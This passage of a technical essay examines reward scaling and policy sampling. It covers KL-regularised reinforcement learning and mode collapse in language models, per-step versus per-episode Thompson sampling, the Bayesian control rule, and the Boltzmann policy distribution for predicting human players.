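In principle, observed choices could fix the unit of reward. Tolpin and Dobkin define preferences as "probabilities of choices under clairvoyance", meaning the person knows what each option will lead to. If the commuter knows both trip times and takes the faster road on 73 mornings out of 100, her log-odds of taking it are 1.0, so the one-minute gap is worth one unit. If she takes it on 90 mornings, the gap is worth 2.2 units.

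One advantage of such a measurement is that her choices can show it to be wrong. If a minute is worth one unit, she should choose the faster road 88% of the time when it saves two minutes and 99% of the time when it saves five. If her choices didn't follow this curve, no single unit would describe them.

The measurement would not be very precise, though. With 73 choices of the faster road out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the value of a minute runs from about 0.55 to 1.4 units. If she took the faster road every time, we could only conclude that a minute is probably worth more than about 3.5 units.

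The inferred value of a minute also depends on the model. Suppose she faces the original problem with the jam and takes the river road on 61% of mornings. This behaviour implies that a minute is worth one unit under the policy posterior, but only 0.43 units under entropy-regularised control with α = 1.

Even a perfect measurement couldn't justify choosing at random. If the size of the commuter's rewards depends on how consistently she chooses, then sampling from those rewards only reproduces how she already behaves. Tolpin and Dobkin would not object, since they treat the choice probabilities as basic.

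Under the policy posterior, the unit does not carry over reliably from simple choices to complicated plans, which limits its usefulness. For example, someone who chooses the better of two options 99.3% of the time when asked directly would choose it only 62% of the time if the same choice came up by chance in one episode out of ten.

### The same formula in language-model training

Developers of language models use a closely related formula, in which a parameter, β, sets the unit explicitly. During reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer y to a prompt and receives a reward r(y). To keep the model π close to a reference version π_ref, usually the one that training started from, developers maximise

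E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the trained model writes. It is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. By the same calculation that led to softmax, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

This has the same form as the policy posterior, with whole answers in place of policies, the reference model in place of the base measure, and 1/β as the reward scale. All the randomness in the answer comes from the model's own sampling, so the problem with rarely reached states doesn't arise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this kind of training as inference and argues that plain reward maximisation is the wrong objective for language models, because it makes their output collapse onto too few answers.

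As in Tolpin's method, multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The number of alternatives also matters, because many slightly worse answers can together outweigh a few excellent ones. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) groups answers by reward. At the optimum, each group's weight relative to the best group depends on its total probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two groups.

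GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, consider two answers that are equally probable under the reference model and have rewards that differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the answer with the higher reward is e¹⁰⁰ times as probable at the optimum, a factor of more than 10⁴³. In Tolpin's terms, the gap is 100 units. A model that reached this optimum would show almost no variety except among answers with nearly identical rewards.

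When two answers have the same reward, β has no effect on their relative odds. An answer that is 15 times as probable as another under the reference model is still 15 times as probable at the optimum. When the answer with the higher reward is less probable under the reference model, β determines which answer is more probable at the optimum. In one of the paper's examples, an answer with a reward of 1 is less probable under the reference model than an answer with a reward of 0.75, and it becomes more probable only when β falls below about 0.13.

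GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to write either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either answer. They tried several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the two numbers, usually "1", which it had favoured from the start.

They then changed the rewards so that every good answer would be equally probable at the optimum. A good answer y gets the reward

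r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

where z is a good answer that the reference model finds especially likely. The added term cancels the reference model's preference for z over y. With these rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. The method corrects the base measure, much as counting the commuter's two hill policies as one option would.

The formula doesn't fully explain why the ordinary runs collapsed. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimum would have kept the starting model's odds between them. It would still include both numbers unless that model almost never wrote "2". *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also points out that models often become less varied in training, even though the objective doesn't favor changing the proportions of their correct answers.

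One explanation, from *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026), is that the model may be unable to represent the optimum. In a small example, a model writes sequences of three symbols, which are correct if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses the last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it can't learn the rule in general, but it can still succeed by always writing the same correct sequence. Its most likely sequence had a probability of 37% at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.1. Other versions of the same restricted model stayed much closer to the ideal spread over all nine correct sequences, but they were correct less often, so training with a small β did not select them.

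Dymetman also argues that β has "no transparent meaning", and suggests specifying the desired share of correct answers, μ, instead. If a share A of the reference model's answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and others 0, the required setting is

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A )

A model that starts out right 10% of the time needs β = 0.23 to be right 90% of the time, while one that starts at 50% needs β = 0.45. If one answer in 1,024 is correct, a success rate of one half requires 1/β = 6.9, the same threshold as in the problem with ten choices. Having the developer pick β to get a desired success rate is a practical way to fix the unit, but β then no longer measures how certain anyone is of a preference.

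Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimal policy gives some probability to every answer that the reference model does, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but it allows an answer to have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is so small that nobody would ever see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the expected-return term creates the pressure towards collapse. The penalty only counteracts that pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully.

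*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports results for a model with half a billion parameters, with β between 0.001 and 0.3. At β = 0.3 on the PantryPlan task, the trained model had a diversity score of 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and eight attempts included at least one correct answer 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, the same β limited that success rate to 20.7%, while a method that replays correct answers found earlier in training reached 81.6%. Both methods had low diversity scores on MathIR, 0.10 with the penalty and 0.04 with replay. A value of β that preserves variety with little loss in performance on one task can therefore prevent a model from learning another.

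Training stages other than reinforcement learning also affect variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows a model through several stages of training after its initial training on text. Over these stages, a measure of how much its answers to the same prompt differ in meaning fell from 0.32 to 0.12. The reinforcement learning stage increased this kind of variety on most tasks, so on those tasks the loss came from earlier stages.

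## Drawing a new policy at every step or keeping one

An agent that samples from the policy posterior also has to decide how long to follow each policy it draws. Tolpin's agent draws a new one at every decision. When actions earn reward only in combination, the agent can lose most of its reward this way, even if nearly every policy it might draw is good.

### Repeating the first choice

Suppose an agent chooses left or right, which takes it to one of two rooms, where it chooses left or right again. It earns 5 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. A deterministic policy specifies one action for the start and one for each room, so there are eight policies. Four of them return 5 and the other four return 0. An agent that draws one policy from the posterior and keeps it gets the reward with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + 1) = 0.993.

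Now let the agent draw a new action from p* at each step, and suppose it has gone left. Half of the policy posterior belongs to policies that start with left, and these prescribe left in the left room with probability 0.993. The other half belongs to policies that start with right, which never reach the left room and are therefore evenly split there, like the hill policies at the commuter's jam. Together this gives

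p*(left | left room) = ½ × 0.993 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.747

Larger rewards can raise the 0.993 to 1 but don't change the second term, so the agent that redraws its policy at every step succeeds at most 75% of the time, whatever the reward scale.

The loss from drawing a new policy at every step grows with the number of steps. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward at each end. Each end is N steps away and an episode lasts N steps, so the agent must take every step in the same direction to reach a reward. With very large rewards, an agent that keeps one policy almost always succeeds. An agent that redraws can take its first step either way, but then continues in the same direction with probability 3/4 at each step, so it succeeds with probability (3/4)^(N−1). That is 0.32 for five steps, 0.075 for ten and 0.004 for twenty.

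The agent can avoid this without choosing a policy in advance if, at each step, it draws only from policies that agree with the actions it has already taken. After going left, it ignores the four policies that start with right and repeats its choice with probability 0.993. This produces exactly the same behaviour as drawing one policy and keeping it, because the probability of a series of choices is the product of the probability of each choice given the earlier ones.

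Ruling out policies that disagree with the agent's past actions differs from replanning because it accounts for what the agent did but not for chance events, such as the commuter's traffic jam.

| Rule | Repeats the first choice | Detours at the jam |
|---|---|---|
| New draw from p* at each step | 0.747 | 0.73 |
| One policy, kept for the episode | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| New draws that agree with past actions | 0.993 | 0.88 |
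| Replanning in each state | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

Tolpin's August revision contains both of the first two distributions. According to one of its propositions, when a particle reaches a new state, the ideal proposal is the probability of each action given the actions the particle has already fixed elsewhere. Averaging over those earlier actions gives p*. The revision uses one trained table, q(a|s), to approximate the conditional distribution during a sweep and p* when the agent acts.

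One table cannot match both distributions, since the first gives a probability of 0.993 and the second 0.747. Training moves the table toward the first. Only particles that went left draw an action in the left room, so the best proposal there repeats the first choice with probability 0.993. An agent that acts from a well-trained q would therefore do much better in this problem than one that samples exactly from p*.

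In some problems, the trained proposal q can't reproduce a kept policy, because the agent draws a new action from q each time it visits a state, while a particle reuses the action it took there before.

### Whether an agent's own actions are evidence

Researchers who study learning have argued about redrawing for longer. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, consider a designer who has a good policy for each of several possible environments but doesn't know which environment the agent will face. Their *Bayesian control rule* mixes the policies at every step:

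P(a | history) = Σ_m P(a | m, history) v_m

Here m is a possible environment, P(a | m, history) is the probability that the policy designed for m takes action a, and v_m is the current weight of m. Following this rule is the same as drawing an environment at every step, with probabilities given by the current weights, and taking an action from the policy designed for it.

The weights change only with observations:

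v_m ∝ P(m) × Π P(o | m, history, a)

The product has one factor for each observation o the agent has made so far. Each factor is the probability of o given what happened before it, including the agent's action a. The product does not include the probabilities of the actions.

The commuter example shows why the agent's own actions have to be left out of the evidence. On her first morning in town, she gives equal weight to the hypotheses that the bridge is mostly clear, which makes the river road best, and that it is mostly jammed, which makes the hill road best. Suppose she draws the first hypothesis and takes the river road. If she treated her own choice as an observation, she would reason that she would never have taken this road under the policy for a mostly jammed bridge. That hypothesis's weight would then fall to zero, and no number of jams could raise it again. The Bayesian control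 rule updates the weights only on the traffic at the bridge, so her choice leaves them equal.

*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) treats the rule at greater length and proves that, under mild assumptions, the agent's behaviour converges to that of the policy designed for the true environment.

Whether an agent should take its own earlier actions into account depends on what it is uncertain about. The commuter learns nothing about the bridge from her choice of road. In the repeated choice, the hypotheses are the agent's own policies, so the agent does better if it takes into account that going left first rules out the policies that start with right.

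Tolpin's recurrent Thompson sampling amounts to the Bayesian control rule with policies as the hypotheses and weights that never change, because no observation is evidence about them. Whether this makes sense depends on where the draws come from. If the commuter takes the hill road because she has a lasting taste for it, her choice is evidence of that taste, which she should take into account at the next junction. If a random number generator picked the road, her choice is no evidence of what she wants. But in either case she can no longer follow the policies that choose the river road, so she has no reason to use them to decide what to do on the hill.

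The criterion behind the Bayesian control rule doesn't detect this kind of failure. Ortega and Braun derive the rule by minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour and that of the policy that suits the true environment. The mixture minimises this divergence at every step. But matching a policy's actions as closely as possible at each step does not always earn most of that policy's reward, as a well-known experiment with a chain of states shows.

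### How long learning agents keep a draw

The chain in the tutorial by Russo and colleagues has 2N + 1 states, and the agent starts in the middle. Only one of the two ends has a reward, and the agent initially considers each end equally likely to have it. The agent knows how its moves work and needs N steps in the same direction to reach an end.

An agent that draws one hypothesis per episode walks straight to one of the ends. It either finds the reward or learns that the reward is at the other end, so a single episode is enough to learn the best policy. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step moves left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. With N = 10, it reaches an end in one episode out of 512 on average, and each additional step to the end doubles the average number of episodes needed, so the advantage of drawing once per episode can grow without limit.

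This 1/2 chance of continuing is lower than the 3/4 for p* in the corridor. Every hypothesis in the tutorial's chain prescribes the same direction in all states, so half of the draws make the agent turn back. In the corridor, half of the policy posterior reflects no preference about what happens on the agent's side and prescribes continuing half of the time.

Russo and colleagues also ran the comparison with an agent that knows much less at the start. Its prior treats all transition probabilities as equally likely and gives every reward a standard normal distribution. Drawing at every step then does less badly, because the agent can learn something useful from single moves, but it still does worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap again widens as the chain gets longer. Drawing once per episode also saves computation, since the agent solves for the best policy once per episode instead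 of at every step.

Many tasks have no episodes, so the designer has to decide how long the agent should keep a draw. According to Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Strens suggested in 2000 that an agent follow each draw for one episode or for about as many steps as it needs to plan ahead. Leike's agent keeps each draw for an *effective horizon*, the number of steps that account for all but a share ε of discounted future reward. If each step counts for 1% less than the one before and ε is 0.01, the effective horizon is about 460 steps. In Leike's algorithm, ε shrinks over time, so the agent keeps later draws for longer.

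*Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) describes the tradeoff between switching policies often and keeping each one longer. If the agent gives up a policy before its benefits can appear, it may never learn which policy is best. If it keeps a policy much longer than that, it keeps acting on outdated beliefs while new data arrive. Each switch can also reduce reward, because the agent may have to leave a position that suited the old policy but doesn't suit the new one. A common solution is to double the period between successive draws, so the number of switches grows only logarithmically with time.

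The timing of the draws can also invalidate the usual proof that Thompson sampling works. The proof requires that the average reward in the sampled world equal the average reward in the true one. Osband and Van Roy give a counterexample with one state and one action, where the reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent redraws as soon as it receives a reward, or after 1,000 steps without one. It discovers the error after one step if it wrongly draws a reward of 0, but keeps the draw for all 1,000 steps if it wrongly draws a reward of 1. Over the first 1,000 steps, the sampled rewards therefore exceed the true ones by about 250 on average. The counterexample reveals a gap in a published proof for one such schedule, but doesn't show that these schedules perform badly.

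In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments*, Xu, Dong and Van Roy (2022) avoid the problem by resampling at random times. At every step, their agent draws a new model of the world with probability 1 − γ and otherwise keeps its current policy. The decision to redraw is independent of both the true world and the sampled one.

In this method, the discount factor γ is also the probability that the agent keeps its current policy at each step, so the probability that it is still using a policy h steps after drawing it is γ^h. The expected total reward between two draws is therefore the sum over h of γ^h times the expected reward at step h, which is the policy's discounted return. An agent that plans with discount factor γ is planning for the period during which it will follow the plan, which averages 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

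A fixed γ doesn't make the average loss per step vanish, so the periods have to lengthen as the agent gains experience. For a world with S states and A actions and a run of T steps, Xu and colleagues set

γ = 1 − √(SA/T)

With six states and two actions, this means keeping each draw for an average of 100 steps in a run of 120,000 steps, and 1,000 steps in a run of 12 million. The expected regret then grows no faster than τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, where τ measures how long it takes to estimate a policy's average reward.

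They tested the method on RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a reward of 0.005 at the left end, where the agent starts, and 1 at the right end. Over 50 runs, it did about as well as an algorithm that redraws partly according to how often the agent has visited each state, and much better than one that doubles the time between draws. All three keep each draw for many steps, so the experiment compares schedules for redrawing and doesn't test whether keeping a policy is better than drawing a new one at every step.

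In a second test, Xu and colleagues gave the agent a description of its position instead of the state's number and used neural networks to estimate values. With γ = 0.99, the agent's average loss per step shrank over time, but the loss of a standard network that took a random action 10% of the time did not. The two agents explored in quite different ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the redraw schedule.

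Exactly when a new policy is drawn may often matter little. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (2018) recommends drawing one about once per episode in Atari games. In its tests on one game, Assault, drawing more often didn't make much difference.

### When there is nothing to learn

The regret bounds don't apply to Tolpin's agent because it isn't learning, but interrupted plans are still a problem for it. The corridor has no unknown rewards, yet an agent that draws a new policy at every step fails there for the same reason as in the tutorial's chain.

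There is less reason to redraw after a while here than there is for a learner, which eventually has to replace an old draw because it has new data. The policy posterior never changes, so an old draw is as good as a new one. Of the problems that Osband and Van Roy describe, acting on outdated beliefs disappears, while switching and giving up too early remain. This favours keeping one policy for the whole episode.

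Redrawing does better than keeping one policy when the agent can recover from a bad draw. In Tolpin's problem of taking a reward or passing, an agent that draws one policy and keeps it gets the reward in 73% of episodes. If passing leads back to the same choice with probability 0.99, an agent that redraws on each visit gets the reward in 99.6% of episodes. Redrawing helps here because one good draw is enough, but it hurts in the corridor, where one bad draw ruins the episode. An agent that follows the best policy doesn't risk a bad draw in either case.

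### Predicting people who keep a policy

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) use the same exponential distribution over policies to predict what people do, assuming that each person keeps one policy. The usual model of human choice, which they call Boltzmann rationality, is the same as entropy-regularised control. They object that its predictions, once the rewards are fixed, depend only on the current state and not on past behaviour. If someone has walked to work by a slightly longer route four days in a row, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

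Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a prior over policies, in which each policy's probability is proportional to exp(βJ(π)) times a base measure. An observer who sees a few of a person's actions can rule out policies that make those actions unlikely and use the remaining ones to predict what the person will do next.

Their policies can be stochastic, which makes the base measure important. It is a *Dirichlet distribution*, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with a parameter α that controls how consistent people are. A small α favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. For two equally good routes, the chance that someone who has taken the first route n times in a row will take it again is

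(n + α)/(n + 2α)

With α = 0.2, the value used in most of the experiments, this is 0.86 after one day and 0.95 after four. With α = 1, it is 0.67 and 0.83. If all policies were deterministic, one day would be enough to be certain.

The distribution is too complicated to compute exactly, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximated it with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of 1,000 random numbers. Each list produces a different policy. Training favoured policies with high returns but kept them varied. For most predictions, they then drew 50,000 policies and recorded one run of each. They trained a second network on these runs to predict the next action from the earlier ones, and used no human behaviour to train either network.

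They set β to 10 because a smaller value led to returns near zero. One would expect this if many poor policies outweigh the few good ones when rewards are small, as in the problem with ten choices in a row.

The first test used simulated people who repeatedly walk around an obstacle to pick apples and bring them back. Each person has a usual direction for the way out and one for the way back, and follows them between 50% and 100% of the time. The distribution over policies predicted their moves better than Boltzmann rationality did, especially for the most consistent people. It was also better for people who chose a direction at random each time, because even they never turn around halfway. The distribution over policies captures this, while Boltzmann rationality keeps predicting that they will turn back.

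The main test used recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' next actions no better than random guessing in any layout. The distribution over policies did almost as well as a model trained directly on other people's games. In one typical pattern, a player made the same inefficient move each time they reached a certain position. Unlike Boltzmann rationality, the distribution over policies learned to predict this move.

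Part of this success has little to do with rewards. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing for a moment. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested a version that ignores rewards and uses only the base measure. On all actions, it seemed to predict about as well as the full model, but it had mainly learned that players often stand still. When they left out the "stay" actions, this version did poorly and Boltzmann rationality improved, but the full model was still better than both. So rewards help predict what players do when they move, while the assumption of consistency accounts for much of the advantage across all actions.

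The model also helped train an artificial partner for the game. When paired with a program that imitates human players, partners trained with policies from the distribution did better than partners trained with Boltzmann rationality in all three layouts. Letting the partner remember the other player's past actions made little difference, perhaps because partners with memory are harder to train.

These results support the exponential formula as a description of people only when it is combined with lasting policies. Tolpin's agent samples from p* at every step, and each draw is independent, so an observer could learn nothing from its past actions. In that respect, it resembles the model that failed in Overcooked.

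Laidlaw and Dragan also interpret the spread differently from Tolpin. In their experiments the rewards are known, and departures from the best policy are mistakes, which may persist because of habits, biases or limited time to think. Tolpin treats the same kind of spread as uncertainty about preferences. Predictions of behaviour can't be used to tell which interpretation is right, since a lasting mistake and a lasting preference can lead to the same actions.

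### Lasting and momentary tastes

Economists use the term *dynamic random utility* for models in which a person makes a series of choices and their tastes may change from one choice to the next. Rust's model is an extreme case, in which the person has entirely new tastes at every choice. At the other extreme, a person's tastes differ from other people's but never change.

A single day's choices can't distinguish these cases, but a longer record can. Suppose commuters take the hill road on 27% of mornings overall. If their tastes are new every day, someone who took the hill road yesterday takes it today with probability 0.27. If their tastes never change, that probability is 1. If each commuter keeps yesterday's tastes with probability 0.9 and otherwise draws new ones, the probability of taking the hill road today is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.27 ≈ 0.93 for someone who took it yesterday, and 0.03 for someone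 who took the river road. Over 250 working days, a commuter with new tastes every morning changes roads about 98 times, and one who keeps them with probability 0.9 changes about 10 times.

In the repeated choice, the agent does well with either lasting or momentary tastes. With lasting tastes for whole policies, it keeps its policy and succeeds with probability 0.993. With momentary tastes, as in Rust's model, an agent that has gone left compares a reward of 5 with a reward of 0, each with a new Gumbel shock, and repeats its choice with probability 0.993. The poor result, 0.747, arises only if the agent draws new tastes for whole policies at every step and still credits policies that start with right for a reward it can no longer reach. Changing preferences therefore can't justify following p* in such problems.

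How long to keep a taste also depends on what counts as one plan. If Bob drew a breakfast policy once and kept it for life, he would eat the same dish every morning. To have eggs on 60% of mornings, he needs to draw a new policy each day, but he can keep it until he finishes cooking.

### Redrawing now and then

Tolpin briefly proposes a compromise called *stochastic memoisation*, in which a particle that returns to a state usually reuses its recorded action but sometimes draws a new one. This is meant to reduce the harm when a particle commits early to an action that achieves nothing, such as pushing against a wall. Tolpin doesn't specify how often to redraw and reports no tests of the idea.

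Even rare redraws could change the trained behaviour considerably. In the problem of taking or passing, suppose passing leads back to the same choice with probability 0.99. Under the strict rule, the best one-particle proposal takes the reward with probability 0.73. If particles redraw on one return in ten, a particle loses less by passing, because it will probably get another chance to take the reward. The best one-particle proposal then takes it with probability 0.54. If particles redraw on every return, the probability is 0.50.

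The chance of returning would thus affect the agent's choices again, as it does under entropy regularisation. The agent would gain little from the change, because it already draws a new action on every visit and can recover from a bad one. It would get the reward in about 99% of episodes with either the strict proposal or the one trained with occasional redraws.
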